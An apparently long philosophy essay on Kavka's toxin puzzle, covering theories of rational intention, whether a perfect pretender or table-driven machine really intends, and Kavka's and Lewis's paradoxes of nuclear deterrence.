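Temptation shows why plans need some authority. Suppose a woman resolves before dinner to stop at one glass of wine, because she wants to work afterwards. When the waiter comes round, she would rather have another glass than a productive evening. By morning she will again prefer to have worked. A sophisticated planner who goes by her preference at the table expects to give in, and so cannot make the resolution. Most people think that she can make it and should keep it. A resolute planner does keep it. But according to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman's complaint is that resolution also ties people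 to plans when a new ranking of their options should change their minds.

Bratman's solution is a *no-regret condition*. As MIT OpenCourseWare describes it, sticking with a resolution against a present preference is rational if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck with it and would regret it if you hadn't. The woman at dinner meets both parts of the condition, because in the morning she will be glad she refused the wine and would have been sorry if she had accepted it.

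The toxin contestant fails on both. If she drinks the toxin, she will look back on a day of illness that got her nothing she didn't already have. If she pours it away, she will have the money and her health, and nothing to regret. So it is rational for her to pour it away, and by the linking principle she can't rationally intend at midnight to drink it.

Gauthier could reply that a contestant who has drunk the toxin won't be sorry overall. She is $990,000 better off than the people who couldn't form the intention, and she may think of the illness as what she gave in return for the money. Someone who pays for a meal after eating it doesn't usually regret paying. But Bratman can say that being glad to have had a plan is different from being glad to have carried out its last step. The contestant may well be glad she intended to drink and still wish she had changed her mind at noon.

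The no-regret condition also implies that the farmer who retires to Florida, with no reputation to protect and no concern for his neighbour, should not return the help, because he would regret having done so. He therefore can't sincerely promise to return it, and anyone who accepts the condition must agree that the neighbour is right to refuse him. This result is awkward but seems bearable, since few people are as indifferent as this farmer, and most would feel bad about cheating someone who had helped them. It does mean giving up Gauthier's claim that the farmers could have got the harvest in through rationality alone.

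Some philosophers who share Bratman's interest in looking back doubt that regret in general is the right test. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to his account and replaces it with one based on self-trust. On that view, a person looking back assesses the relation between the self who formed the intention and the self who acted on it. The contestant would then have to ask whether she should have trusted her earlier self, who made the resolution at midnight, as well as whether she liked the outcome.

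### Does a good intention make a good act?

Gauthier and McClennen both connect the rationality of forming an intention with the rationality of carrying it out. In *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, Mele (1996) directs most of his criticism at how each of them makes this connection. His earlier example of Ted, who will drink any toxin near him whatever he intends, gives a reason to doubt the connection. Ted's intention is rational, but, as Rudy-Hiller notes, Mele concluded that carrying it out might not be. If so, an intention can be rational even when the act isn't. This would also be a problem for Bratman, because the linking principle rules out such intentions.

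Levy examines two arguments that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. One treats the contestant's intention as a promise to herself, which Levy rejects because intending to do something isn't promising oneself to do it. The other is Gauthier's. Levy objects that Gauthier hasn't ruled out another description of the same facts, in which it is rational for the contestant to make herself irrational. On that description, she has good reason to become the sort of person who drinks, even though drinking in the afternoon is foolish.

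Gauthier had anticipated this. He imagines an objector, who he says might be Derek Parfit, advising the farmer to convince himself, falsely, that he will have enough reason to return the help. Gauthier thinks this advice sounds plausible because people assume that action is like belief. A belief is true or false however the believer reached it, so it makes sense to say that someone would benefit from a false belief. Gauthier denies that particular acts have a similar standard, independent of good deliberation, that could make drinking a mistake. In his view, if the best way to deliberate leads to drinking, then drinking is rational and the contestant has no false belief about it.

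Gauthier concedes that the objector's position is consistent. He complains that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating and says that his own account avoids this, though he admits not completely. A person might be safer if she could sincerely make a disastrous threat, but on Gauthier's view she can't, because carrying it out would be irrational. Her rationality then keeps her from something she wants. Since both accounts are sometimes self-defeating, the complaint alone is no reason to prefer his, and Gauthier is left arguing that his is self-defeating less often.

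### Is the prize the wrong kind of reason?

Some philosophers think the contestant fails for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on what would be rational in the afternoon. Rudy-Hiller attributes the view to Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) and to later work by her and Nishi Shah. On this view, a person can form an intention by deliberating only if she considers reasons for the intended act. An intention to drink settles whether to drink. The prize has no bearing on that question, because it is only a reason to intend to drink, and so the wrong kind of reason.

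Against this, Rudy-Hiller collects cases in which people seem to form intentions for the benefits of having them. James Morauta, who defended reasons to intend in 2010, and Randolph Clarke both describe someone who decides now between two options so that she can stop thinking about them and do something important. A student might choose between two job offers tonight so that she can concentrate on tomorrow's exam. Thomas Pink describes someone who chooses an option because her intention to take it will be firmer than an intention to take another would be. She might pick the seaside over the mountains because she knows she would keep wavering about the mountains.

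A defender of Hieronymi could say that the exam gives the student a reason to decide tonight, but that the merits of the jobs still determine what she decides. This reply works less well for the holiday, where the firmness of the intention helps determine which place the traveller picks. So Hieronymi's view is probably too strict as a general account. But the student would be content with either job, and the traveller with either place, so neither has to intend something she has good reason to avoid and no reason to do.

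Semerani thinks the puzzle really raises a similar question. People can intend to do things despite having reasons against them. They can also intend things they have no particular reason to do, if the intention itself brings some benefit. Why, then, can't they form an intention for its benefits when they have reasons against the act? In a 2025 talk, Semerani rejected three answers: that the benefits of having an intention are not real reasons for it, that people can form intentions only when they see a reason for the act, and that an intention is or entails a belief that one will act.

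Rejecting the third answer means rejecting the strong belief constraint but not the weak one. The weak constraint also fits the cases Semerani describes. Someone who decides to skip the gym fully expects to skip it, even though she has reasons to go. The traveller expects to go to the seaside because nothing will tempt her to change her mind, whereas the toxin contestant expects to change hers.

Rudy-Hiller traces the contestant's difficulty to her belief that she will have no motive for drinking. He argues that her lack of a justification can't be what stops her, because people often intend things they consider unjustified, as when they are weak-willed or want something because it is bad. He thinks his account is compatible with Bratman's, since his explains why she can't form the intention at midnight, while Bratman's concerns whether a rational person would keep it until the afternoon.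 A contestant who wanted to drink out of bravado, or to annoy her daughter the lawyer, could pass the scan without satisfying Bratman's condition.

### Planning to ignore the evidence

Beddor finds the same structure in a puzzle about knowledge. Suppose you know that you left your copy of Hume's *Treatise* on your desk. Any evidence that it isn't there must be misleading, since it is evidence against something true. The puzzle is why you shouldn't resolve now to ignore it.

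Gilbert Harman gave the standard answer, which is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose that knowing something requires a confidence of at least 0.95, and that your confidence that a book is on your desk is 0.96. If a colleague tells you that she has just checked your desk and the book isn't there, your confidence should fall below 0.95. You no longer know where the book is, so you aren't entitled to dismiss what she said. Saul Kripke saw that this explains why you shouldn't ignore your colleague once she has spoken, but not why you shouldn't resolve beforehand to ignore her, while you still know where the book is.

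Beddor uses the toxin puzzle to fill the gap. You can work out in advance that ignoring her would be irrational when the time comes, and it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational. Like the contestant at midnight, you can see a benefit in the plan now, but you can also see that you will have no good reason to carry it out.

Beddor changes the billionaire's offer to show that a good outcome doesn't remove the problem. The billionaire now pays the contestant for actually drinking the toxin, but in the morning he will erase her memory of the details of the offer. Drinking would make her rich, but in the afternoon she will know only that it would make her sick. Beddor thinks she can't rationally intend tonight to drink it. This is less obvious if she will still remember deciding to drink, since people often carry out plans whose point they have forgotten, and it can be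 sensible to trust those plans.

Beddor distinguishes resolving to ignore evidence from resolving to avoid it, for instance by keeping away from talkative colleagues. He thinks that ignoring evidence is always irrational. Avoiding it is usually irrational too, because I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided the person will use it properly. But someone who knows that she believes too much of what she reads on BuzzFeed may be right not to read it. A similar distinction applies to the toxin. Lying down on Gauthier's couch prevents the afternoon's choice from arising, and may be sensible, while resolving to drink leaves the person to make that choice against her reasons.

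Beddor's parallel won't persuade Gauthier by itself. Gauthier accepts that nobody can rationally intend what they know will be irrational, but he denies that drinking will be irrational. He thinks belief has an independent standard in truth and action doesn't, so he can agree that you shouldn't plan to ignore your colleague and still recommend drinking the toxin. The parallel does help people who already think drinking is irrational, because it shows that the principle they rely on also explains something outside the toxin story.

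### What a pass would reveal about the afternoon

Suppose the scanner is accurate and the billionaire knows only that a contestant has passed. What he should expect the contestant to do tomorrow afternoon depends on who he thinks can pass.

| View | Who can pass | What to expect in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | A rational contestant who compares her plan with having had no plan | She drinks, unless drinking now looks worse than never having taken part |
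| McClennen | A rational contestant who is resolute | She drinks, even after bad luck that she allowed for at midnight |
| Bratman | Only someone irrational or mistaken about her situation | She drinks if she is stubborn, or if she doesn't notice her mistake in time |
| Hieronymi | Someone who sees a reason for drinking itself | She drinks if that reason still seems good to her |
| Mele | Someone who isn't convinced that she won't even try to drink | She may drink, but the billionaire needs to know why she hadn't ruled it out |
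| Rudy-Hiller | Someone who hasn't ruled out having a motive for drinking | She drinks if she has a motive and it lasts |

On every row, a pass is some evidence that she will drink, because even a confused or stubborn person's intention tends to last. But the billionaire can't tell from the pass alone which sort of contestant he has. Suppose 100 people pass, of whom 60 are resolute and understand the offer, while 40 wrongly think they must drink to be paid. If 57 of the resolute ones drink, and half of the others reread the contract before noon and pour the toxin away, then 77 of the 100 will drink. The billionaire could improve his forecast by asking each of them, "When does the money arrive?" Of the 60 who answer correctly, 57 (95 per cent) will drink. This forecast doesn't depend on whether those 57 people are irrational, as Bratman would say, or sane, as Gauthier would.

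## The perfect pretender: is a fake that passes every test still a fake?

In making his forecast, the billionaire assumed that contestants who intended to drink really differed from those who only seemed to, and that his scanner could detect the difference. This is easy to accept when the pretence is poor, but harder when a pretender copies nearly everything a sincere person does and perhaps much of what goes on inside her. Such a pretender either still lacks something that intending requires or really does intend to drink.

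### Pretending to do a thing by doing it

In *Pretending* (1958), J. L. Austin answers the philosopher Errol Bedford, who had claimed that pretence has a limit. Bedford thought a man who scowls and stamps may be pretending to be angry, but is no longer pretending once he smashes the furniture. Austin imagines the man biting the carpet and seriously damaging it, which Bedford would have to count as real anger. But if the man badly needs people to believe he is angry, and the carpet is insured, he may bite it just to convince them. Restraint doesn't show that someone isn't angry either, since many furious people do nothing conspicuous. A lender who accepts this can't set a level of effort beyond which a borrower must be sincere.

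A person who pretends to do something physical does not always have to stop short of doing it. A magician who pretends to saw a girl in half must stop short, but Austin also describes two miscreants who, caught in the act, grab a saw and pretend to be sawing a tree. They will be more convincing if the teeth go into the wood. Similarly, a thief who pretends to be cleaning windows while he takes note of the valuables behind them may clean them very well.

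Austin explains the difference between the thief and the magician by what each is hiding. The thief is hiding his interest in the valuables, which he can do while really cleaning. The magician is hiding that he isn't sawing the girl, so if he really sawed her, he would have nothing to hide.

A swindler can use the thief's method on a lender. He takes out a small loan and repays it on time so that he can get a large one. He really does repay the small loan, but he is still pretending, because he is hiding that he doesn't intend to repay the large one. He can do everything that an honest borrower does in January. Like the magician, though, he can't pretend to intend to repay the large loan by really intending to, because he would then have nothing to hide.

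Bayne (2003), in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending*, thinks that pretended intentions count against Austin. Someone who groans and grimaces while pretending to try to move his hand is concealing an intention, not behaviour. But Austin's account allows for this, since he says only that the hidden reality is *often* behaviour. Austin also requires a pretence to resemble its original in some distinctive way. Nobody can pretend to be angry just by imitating an angry man in perfect control of himself, though it would help to say "I am angry" as well. Similarly, someone pretending to intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow can do little more than say that he intends to.

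Anscombe, in a reply reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, thought Austin was wrong to look for an essence of pretending. Her own rough account was "trying to appear what you are not". Here "what you are not" describes the pretender's aim, and he may be mistaken about his own condition. A man can pretend to be suffering from poison without knowing that he really is. If people can have intentions without realising it, a contestant could similarly pretend to intend to drink while actually intending to, and the scanner would correctly pass her even though she thought she was cheating it.

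Anscombe also asked how anyone could see through a flawless performance. Anger, she says, has an object, an expression, feelings and aims, so if a man's expression is perfect, an observer can still check the rest. He may be shouting about something that he knows suits him very well, or handing out a punishment that his victim enjoys. A brief pain gives an observer much less to check, so if the groans are good enough, it may be impossible to tell whether it is real. Intentions are more like anger, because a perfect declaration in January can still clash with the borrower's other plans.

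But the observer can also be too suspicious. Anscombe points out that the man who eyes the valuables may be the regular window-cleaner on his regular day. Likewise, a borrower who has read up on how lenders pursue defaulters may still intend to repay.

### Perfect actors and a stored table

Suppose the pretender gets the surroundings right as well. Putnam (1965) argued in *Brains and Behavior* that even complete knowledge of how people behave may not reveal what they feel. He imagines "super-spartans" who have trained themselves to suppress every wince and scream, but who will calmly mention that they are in agony. Their descendants, the "super-super-spartans", don't admit to pain at all and even pretend not to know the word. They feel pain, dislike it and think about it, but nothing in their behaviour shows it.

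Putnam compares pain with a disease. Doctors used to recognise polio by its symptoms, but after discovering the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam thinks pain is likewise the normal cause of wincing and screaming, rather than the behaviour itself, so unusual people can be in pain without wincing or screaming.

A lender has the opposite worry, that someone may show all the signs of a state without being in it. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), remarks that perfect pain-pretenders are as easy to imagine as Putnam's spartans. He also designed an imaginary machine to show that something could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. This is harder to accept than the pain case, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence.

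The machine's programmers list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's replies all make sense. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far. It will respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any cleverness in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

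If the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the table would need 10⁶⁰ final replies, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So no real borrower has memorised such a table. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, and he argues that programmers could give a robot all of a person's behaviour in the same way.

Suppose someone lends money to such a robot. Its table includes a promise to repay in June, a polite refusal of an expensive holiday and, when June comes, the payment. The lender gets his money back, but the robot never settled on repaying and only had an entry to look up. Block gives an example elsewhere of how much the cause of a movement can matter. The same motions might be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on the mental state behind them.

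The robot gives the appearance of an intention without having one, but it would be odd to call it a fraud, because it isn't trying to fool anybody. Anscombe thought that a real pretender needs a purpose and the idea that it can get something by seeming to be a certain way. Currie discusses this condition in *Marching, boxing, pretending* in connection with plovers and lapwings, which act as if they had a damaged wing when a predator threatens the nest. By Anscombe's standard, a misleading appearance is not necessarily a pretence, even if it is useful.

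### What an inner test adds

If behaviour can't settle the question, we could examine the brain instead. Putnam supposes that in ordinary people, a characteristic spike in the brain's electrical activity accompanies pain. A sceptic could doubt that the same spikes in the super-super-spartans would prove they feel pain, because researchers have confirmed the connection only in ordinary people. The same objection applies to Kavka's scanner. Doctor X could have calibrated it only on people whose intentions he knew in some other way, and a contestant who has trained to beat it may differ from them.

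Putnam then imagines a richer kind of evidence. Scientists discover brain waves that a simple code turns into English sentences, and in ordinary people the sentences match their unspoken thoughts. The spartans' waves also turn into sentences, many of them complaints about pain. An electrical spike could have almost any cause, but it would be astonishing if some unrelated process produced coherent English. Astronomers use similar reasoning when they infer from lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has checked this directly by heating cadmium there.

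The sceptic might suggest that the spartans produce misleading waves on purpose. Putnam answers that they would then have to produce their waves differently from everyone else, and there is no reason to believe they do if their brains look and work just like other human brains. A scientist has to rule out reasonable alternatives, but not every theory someone could dream up.

He also describes a discovery that would make him doubt the waves. In it, the spartans emit a second kind of wave, which ordinary people don't, and it decodes into gloating about how well the first kind is fooling the Earthlings. Scientists would then have good reason to distrust their earlier readings. So the result of an inner test can be much harder to fake than outward behaviour, but its credibility still depends on how well it fits with everything else, and later findings can overturn it.

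Even an accurate reading of someone's thoughts might not be a reading of an intention. Kavka's contestant could repeat to herself all evening that she will drink the toxin without ever intending to, and a machine that decoded her thoughts would find those words.

### Could an inner fake be perfect?

Suppose a pretender could get every inner signal right as well. *Functionalists* would say that if he also has a state that does everything an intention does, he is no longer pretending. They define a mental state by its causal role, that is, by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states and what it leads the person to do. Putnam, who sketched such a view, noted that a creature's preferences don't depend on whether its chemistry is based on carbon or silicon. But functionalists care about what happens inside, and Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* explains that they think behaviourists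 ascribe mental states to things that don't have them. Functionalists can deny that the table-driven robot intends to repay, because no state inside it plays the right role.

On Bratman's account, the role of an intention includes guiding a person's planning as well as his final act. Suppose a fraudster, to get past a thorough detector, produced a state in himself that did all this. He would work out where the money would come from, give up the holiday and, unless something interfered, pay in June. Functionalists would conclude that he intends to repay, even though he set out to fake it. They can still allow for lesser fakes, such as a trick that produces the signal the scanner picks up without the state that normally causes it.

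Functionalism implies that a head operated by a network of tiny people would have a mind if its internal states played the same roles as an ordinary person's. Block doubts this, and it may be hard to believe. Functionalists often accept it, arguing that internal differences matter only if they affect actual or possible behaviour. Block's table answers that defence, because the machine behaves perfectly and its insides still seem to matter. It doesn't refute functionalism itself, since the machine isn't organised like a person. The doubt about functionalism also seems weaker for intentions than for pain, because pain hurts whatever role it plays. Someone who denied that the fraudster intends to repay would have to say what his state lacks.

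*Interpretationists* think the answer depends on a wider pattern of behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, a person has beliefs, desires and intentions if we can reliably predict what they do by treating them as a rational agent with those states. Davidson held that we ascribe such states together, in the way that makes best sense of someone's speech and conduct as a whole. On such views, whether a borrower intends to repay depends on much more than his condition at the moment he signs.

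Austin describes a man who plays a few strokes of golf to hide what he is really up to, and asks whether he could keep up the pretence all the way round the course without actually playing golf. A photograph of one swing wouldn't show whether he was pretending, and a scan at midnight may be similarly inconclusive. It could be excellent evidence of the wider pattern without being proof, because the same momentary state might fit into different lives. In a drastic version of this idea, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical replica of him. He denied that the replica would have any thoughts, because it would have no history of dealing with the world.

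This is awkward for the billionaire, who pays in the morning for an intention the contestant was supposed to have at midnight. If having the intention depended partly on what she did later, he might discover at four in the afternoon that it had never existed. Interpretationists can avoid this by considering her past and what she *would* do in various circumstances, but not what she actually does later. They have more trouble with the table-driven robot, which displays the whole pattern. They must either credit it with intentions or add some requirement about how it produces its behaviour. Davidson could add such a requirement, because he also held that people's reasons cause the actions they explain.

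*Realists* about inner states believe that the role and the pattern are only evidence of a further fact. Putnam's comparison with polio gives them a good argument. Perhaps a borrower could show every sign anyone knows to look for, inside and out, but lack the state that produces those signs in honest people. A detector that relied on the signs would wrongly pass him.

How much this should worry the lender depends on what the missing state is like. If it is like a virus, researchers may eventually find a test for it, and the fake will have passed only the older tests. A more extreme realist could say that no possible test would reveal it. Anscombe represents a similar idea about anger as a row of dashes, for the angry behaviour, with a dot behind them for the anger itself. She objects that if only the person with the dot could ever identify it, the word "anger" might mean something different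 for each of us, and we might never be able to judge that anyone else was angry. Putnam sensibly says that if someone matches a human being in pain in every respect known to be relevant, and nothing suggests that there are other relevant respects, we shouldn't invent any. The extreme realist gives the lender no evidence that he should worry.

Realists also have to be careful not to assume that the human form of a mental state is the only possible one. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent. A scanner that could detect only the human form of an intention would miss a Martian's real intention to repay a loan.

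### A resolve that vanishes at the last moment

Suppose that from midnight onwards a contestant is disposed to drink the toxin. She wakes up still settled on drinking it, cancels her plans for the evening and asks her husband to look after her. Then, as the vial touches her lips, the disposition vanishes and she puts the toxin down. Did she intend to drink it?

Philosophers have studied dispositions like this in physical objects. In 1994, C. B. Martin described a device that can make a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live beforehand, but no current would flow if someone touched it. In 1997, David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to harden it as soon as anything strikes it. The glass is fragile now, but it wouldn't break if struck. These examples refute the simple idea that being disposed to do something just means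 that one would do it if the occasion arose. Lewis proposed instead that, roughly, the glass is fragile because it has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the property lasted long enough.

Applying Martin and Lewis's idea to the contestant goes beyond what they argued, since they were not discussing intentions. If the idea applies to her, she was disposed to drink at midnight, because her state would have led her to drink if it had lasted. Whether she *intended* to drink seems to depend on why that state didn't last.

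Suppose an intruder has planted a device in her brain that removes her resolve when a glass touches her lips. We would naturally say that she intended to drink and the device stopped her. Functionalists can agree if they define an intention's role by what the state would do without interference. Interpretationists can point out that her whole day makes sense if she meant to drink, and realists can say that the underlying state was there until the device removed it.

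Now suppose there is no device and she loses her nerve. If this happens once, she probably intended to drink and then abandoned the intention. But if she has resolved to drink forty times and put down the vial each time, interpretationists will begin to doubt that she ever settles on drinking, even if her midnight scans look like everyone else's. Functionalists face a difficult decision, because an intention is supposed to control what a person does when the time comes, and hers never do. Realists can say that she has had forty real intentions, even though none of them led her to drink.

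The case is easier if she remembers the forty vials and is sure the next attempt will end the same way. She then believes she won't drink, so by the weak belief constraint she doesn't intend to, whatever her dispositions are.

A scanner that detects her resolve may still miss whatever will remove it. A wider scan might find a device that is already in her brain at midnight, and a record of her past attempts might reveal her habit of losing her nerve. But if the intruder doesn't plant the device until noon, no scan of her at midnight could find it.

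### Pretending to oneself

Austin set aside pretending to oneself as a derivative case, but Anscombe gave an example that comes close to it. A schoolmaster tells a parent that he has beaten a boy for writing something rude about one of the masters. The parent protests that boys do this all the time, and the schoolmaster replies that the boys he has known don't. Anscombe thinks this is probably not a plain lie, because the schoolmaster would have to reflect for a moment to realise that he knew better. He is being hypocritical, and wants the parent to respect the high principles he seems to have. A borrower can talk himself into a similar frame of mind by dwelling on how reliable he is.

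If it seems to him that he intends to repay, does he? Putnam thinks that anyone in a situation they can't tell apart from being in pain is in pain. But an intention to repay is also supposed to guide what he does between January and June. If he spends freely and plans nothing, like the self-deceived borrower described earlier, functionalists will say that he only believes he intends to repay. Realists can say the same, because the belief and the intention are different states.

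Interpretationists have to weigh his sincere statements against his spending, and in a mild case they may find no definite answer. Anscombe considered a similar question about an actor playing an angry man, who might say that he really is angry because he feels angry and means the words. She thought it would be stupid to argue about whether he was right, as long as everyone was clear about the facts. The lender can take the same attitude if he knows about both the statements and the spending.

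Psychologists have tried to give people mistaken beliefs about their own intentions in the laboratory. Lynn and colleagues (2010) asked people to move a line on a screen through what they believed was a brain–computer interface, but a computer program controlled the line. People reported more intentions to move the line when it moved often than when it moved rarely. They seem to have inferred what they had intended partly from what they saw on the screen.

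The result doesn't prove that they reported intentions they never had. They were following an instruction to move the line, so many of the intentions may have been real, and the movements may have made those intentions easier to notice or remember. An intention to move a line now is also simpler than a resolution about tomorrow afternoon, which a person can check against her other plans.

If the effect does extend to such resolutions, it would be unwise to show contestants their results. Suppose the scanner wrongly passes a contestant at midnight, and she sees a green light. She may conclude that she must have intended to drink the toxin. If the billionaire then gives her a lie test, she will pass that too, but only because she believed the scanner. Her belief might even come true. Austin mentions the rare case of a man who makes himself angry by pretending to be angry. If the contestant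 starts preparing for a day in bed because she thinks she has resolved to drink, she may be on the way to really intending it, though too late to have earned the money.

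## The nuclear threat: when a bluff may be found out

During the Cold War, each superpower faced a version of the contestant's problem. It wanted the other to believe that it would answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, even if retaliating would gain it nothing. Both had spies who might detect a bluff, though neither could scan the brains of the other's leaders. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked what follows if the other side would probably see through a bluff. The toxin puzzle, which came five years later, poses the same problem but assumes that a bluff will be detected.

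### When a defender has to mean it

Kavka describes a superpower, nation N, that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. He says that a defender is in a *special deterrent situation* when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very probably prevent the offence.
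3. The offence and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence, or less.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

N meets the fourth condition because retaliating would kill many millions of civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race, even though it would also punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world.

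The first condition is that the adversary would probably see through a bluff. N has to mean its threat only in that case, because an adversary responds to what it believes N will do, and a bluff that it believed would deter it just as well as a real intention. Kavka gives several reasons why a bluff might be detected. The defender may be a poor liar, or a group that makes decisions collectively. The adversary may be shrewd and know the defender well. N worries about leaks and espionage. But Kavka also admits that "bluffing will be a promising course of action" in general, and that few real situations will therefore meet all four conditions. He took the nuclear case seriously because strategists such as Herman Kahn often claimed that deterrence would work only if the defending nation really intended to retaliate.

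Some invented figures show how good the spies would have to be. Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people in N, and retaliation would kill 100 million in the attacking country. The chance of an attack is 1 per cent if the adversary thinks N means its threat, and 11 per cent if it knows that N is bluffing. Suppose too that the adversary always recognises a real intention. If N really intends to retaliate, the expected number of deaths is

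0.01 × 200 million = 2 million.

If N bluffs, and the adversary discovers one bluff in ten, the chance of an attack is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02.

N won't retaliate, so the expected number of deaths is again 2 million. On these figures, bluffing endangers more people than meaning the threat once the spies expose more than one bluff in ten. So bluffing can be the more dangerous choice even if the spies are much worse than Doctor X's scanner at detecting bluffs. A government that cared only about its own citizens would have a reason to mean the threat if there was any chance of exposure.

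### Three paradoxes

Kavka's first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something you know would be wrong. This contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, according to which it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong. The principle is easy to believe, because a man whose murder plan fails only because his victim has a heart attack seems as bad as a murderer. Similarly, a man who intends to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is hardly any better just because the neighbour stays polite.

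But an intention formed to deter someone is unusual, because if it works, the occasion for carrying it out never arises. The defender may have a reason to intend to retaliate without any desire to do so. Kavka thinks it is right to form the intention in a special deterrent situation, because it may save millions of lives.

The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader can't form the intention to retaliate, though a vengeful one could. She knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. She wouldn't be morally good if she didn't treat those reasons as conclusive, and she wouldn't be rational if she did but was still disposed to retaliate. Pledging to retaliate wouldn't give her the intention, just as muttering didn't give the toxin contestant his.

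Kavka derives a third paradox from these two, that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. She can't do this just by deciding to, so she has to start some process, such as a programme of re-education, that she hopes will give her different values. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. A defender whose threats aren't credible can also hand control of the retaliation to people known to be vengeful, or to an automatic device. The leader who corrupts herself does much the same, but hands control to her own future self.

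An obvious objection is that a good person would probably fail at this re-education and would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that she can do both, bluffing while the re-education is under way and continuing to bluff if it fails. This makes a spy's job harder, because the threat may start as a bluff and become sincere without any change in what the leader says. The leader herself may not know when it has become sincere.

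The second paradox also lets the adversary detect a bluff without spies. If it is convinced that N's leader is rational and good, it can infer that she doesn't intend to retaliate. Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, found a similar weakness in a British government pamphlet, which defended the country's nuclear weapons on the grounds that it would be madness for either side to attack the other. A reader in Moscow could conclude that the British were either mad or bluffing, though Kenny notes that the pamphlet may have meant only that it would be mad to attack first. He also quotes the American strategist Colin Gray, who thought that a country founded on the right to life could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear exchange against civilians.

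This inference is only as reliable as the adversary's knowledge of the leader's character, and governments rarely believe their enemies are so virtuous. It also assumes that Kavka is right about what good and rational people can intend. Kroon (1996) disagrees in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, arguing that a fully rational agent can form and keep the intention to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational, and that much the same is true of a morally good agent. If Kroon is right, evidence of a leader's good character would not show that her threat is a bluff.

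### An objector who would rather pretend

David Gauthier discussed the same kind of case in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984). One objector in his paper suggests that the defender should only pretend to have the intention. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, thinks this misses the point, because "the paradoxical case is one in which that method won't succeed". If pretending would work, the defender should pretend, and there is no paradox.

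Lewis is plainly right as a matter of logic. But his answer also shows that the paradox is little help in judging whether pretence can succeed. Like the toxin puzzle, the paradox assumes a good detector, and the question is what a rational person should do when facing one. The objector would have a better case if he were talking about actual governments and had evidence that their adversaries could be fooled.

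Gauthier and Lewis agree that it can be rational to form the intention to retaliate, but they disagree about what to do if deterrence fails. In 1984, Gauthier held that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out, even though retaliating will do more harm than good by the defender's own standards. Lewis holds that the defender should form the intention but not carry it out. He sees no inconsistency, since forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, though he finds it sad that forming the intention, which is right, might cause the defender to retaliate, which is wrong.

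In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka (1987) sides with Lewis and answers four arguments he finds in Gauthier. Gauthier argues that if retaliation were irrational, rational defenders could not form the intention they need. Kavka replies that they could try to make themselves less rational. Gauthier also objects that Kavka has to call the same person both rational and irrational. Kavka answers that people are often rational at one time and irrational at another.

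The third argument, which resembles McClennen's, is that a rational person assesses whole plans rather than single acts. Kavka answers that she also revises a plan when a lot is at stake and she has important new information. After an attack, the defender knows she can no longer get the benefit for which she formed the intention. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, helps Gauthier by pointing out that the defender always knew deterrence might fail, so its failure alone doesn't show that she made a mistake in committing herself. But Dworkin concludes that retaliating would be irrational, because the defender would have no independent reason to do it and good reason not to.

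Gauthier's last argument is that rational people would achieve more of their aims if it were rational to retaliate. Kavka imagines a billionaire who gives large sums to everyone with some trait we all agree is irrational. The money would give people a reason to acquire the trait, but it wouldn't make the trait rational. If Kavka is right, Gauthier can't show that a way of deliberating is rational just by pointing to its benefits. Gauthier later gave up much of his position on threats, as his 1994 paper shows, though he went on defending promises.

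### Are the weapons enough?

Lewis thought the paradox was "good fun for philosophers" and had nothing to do with American policy. The paradox arises only if someone knows that retaliation would be useless. He argued that after a large nuclear attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were. She wouldn't know how much of the country would survive, which way the winds were blowing, or whether the enemy had done its worst. A counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war. It might also provoke a further attack, and it would certainly kill vast numbers of people who had no say in what their rulers did.

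She can therefore intend to counterattack only if, and only as far as, it would be right. A rational and good person can have this intention without corrupting herself. Lewis argues that it is also frightening enough to deter an attack. Even the most careful strike on unfired missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy would fear losing the missiles. The enemy also can't know exactly what she intends, or that she wouldn't do something worse when angry. Lewis is happy for her to threaten more than she means to do, so his own policy may include some bluffing. The enemy has only to remain unsure, so the policy doesn't depend on fooling anyone completely.

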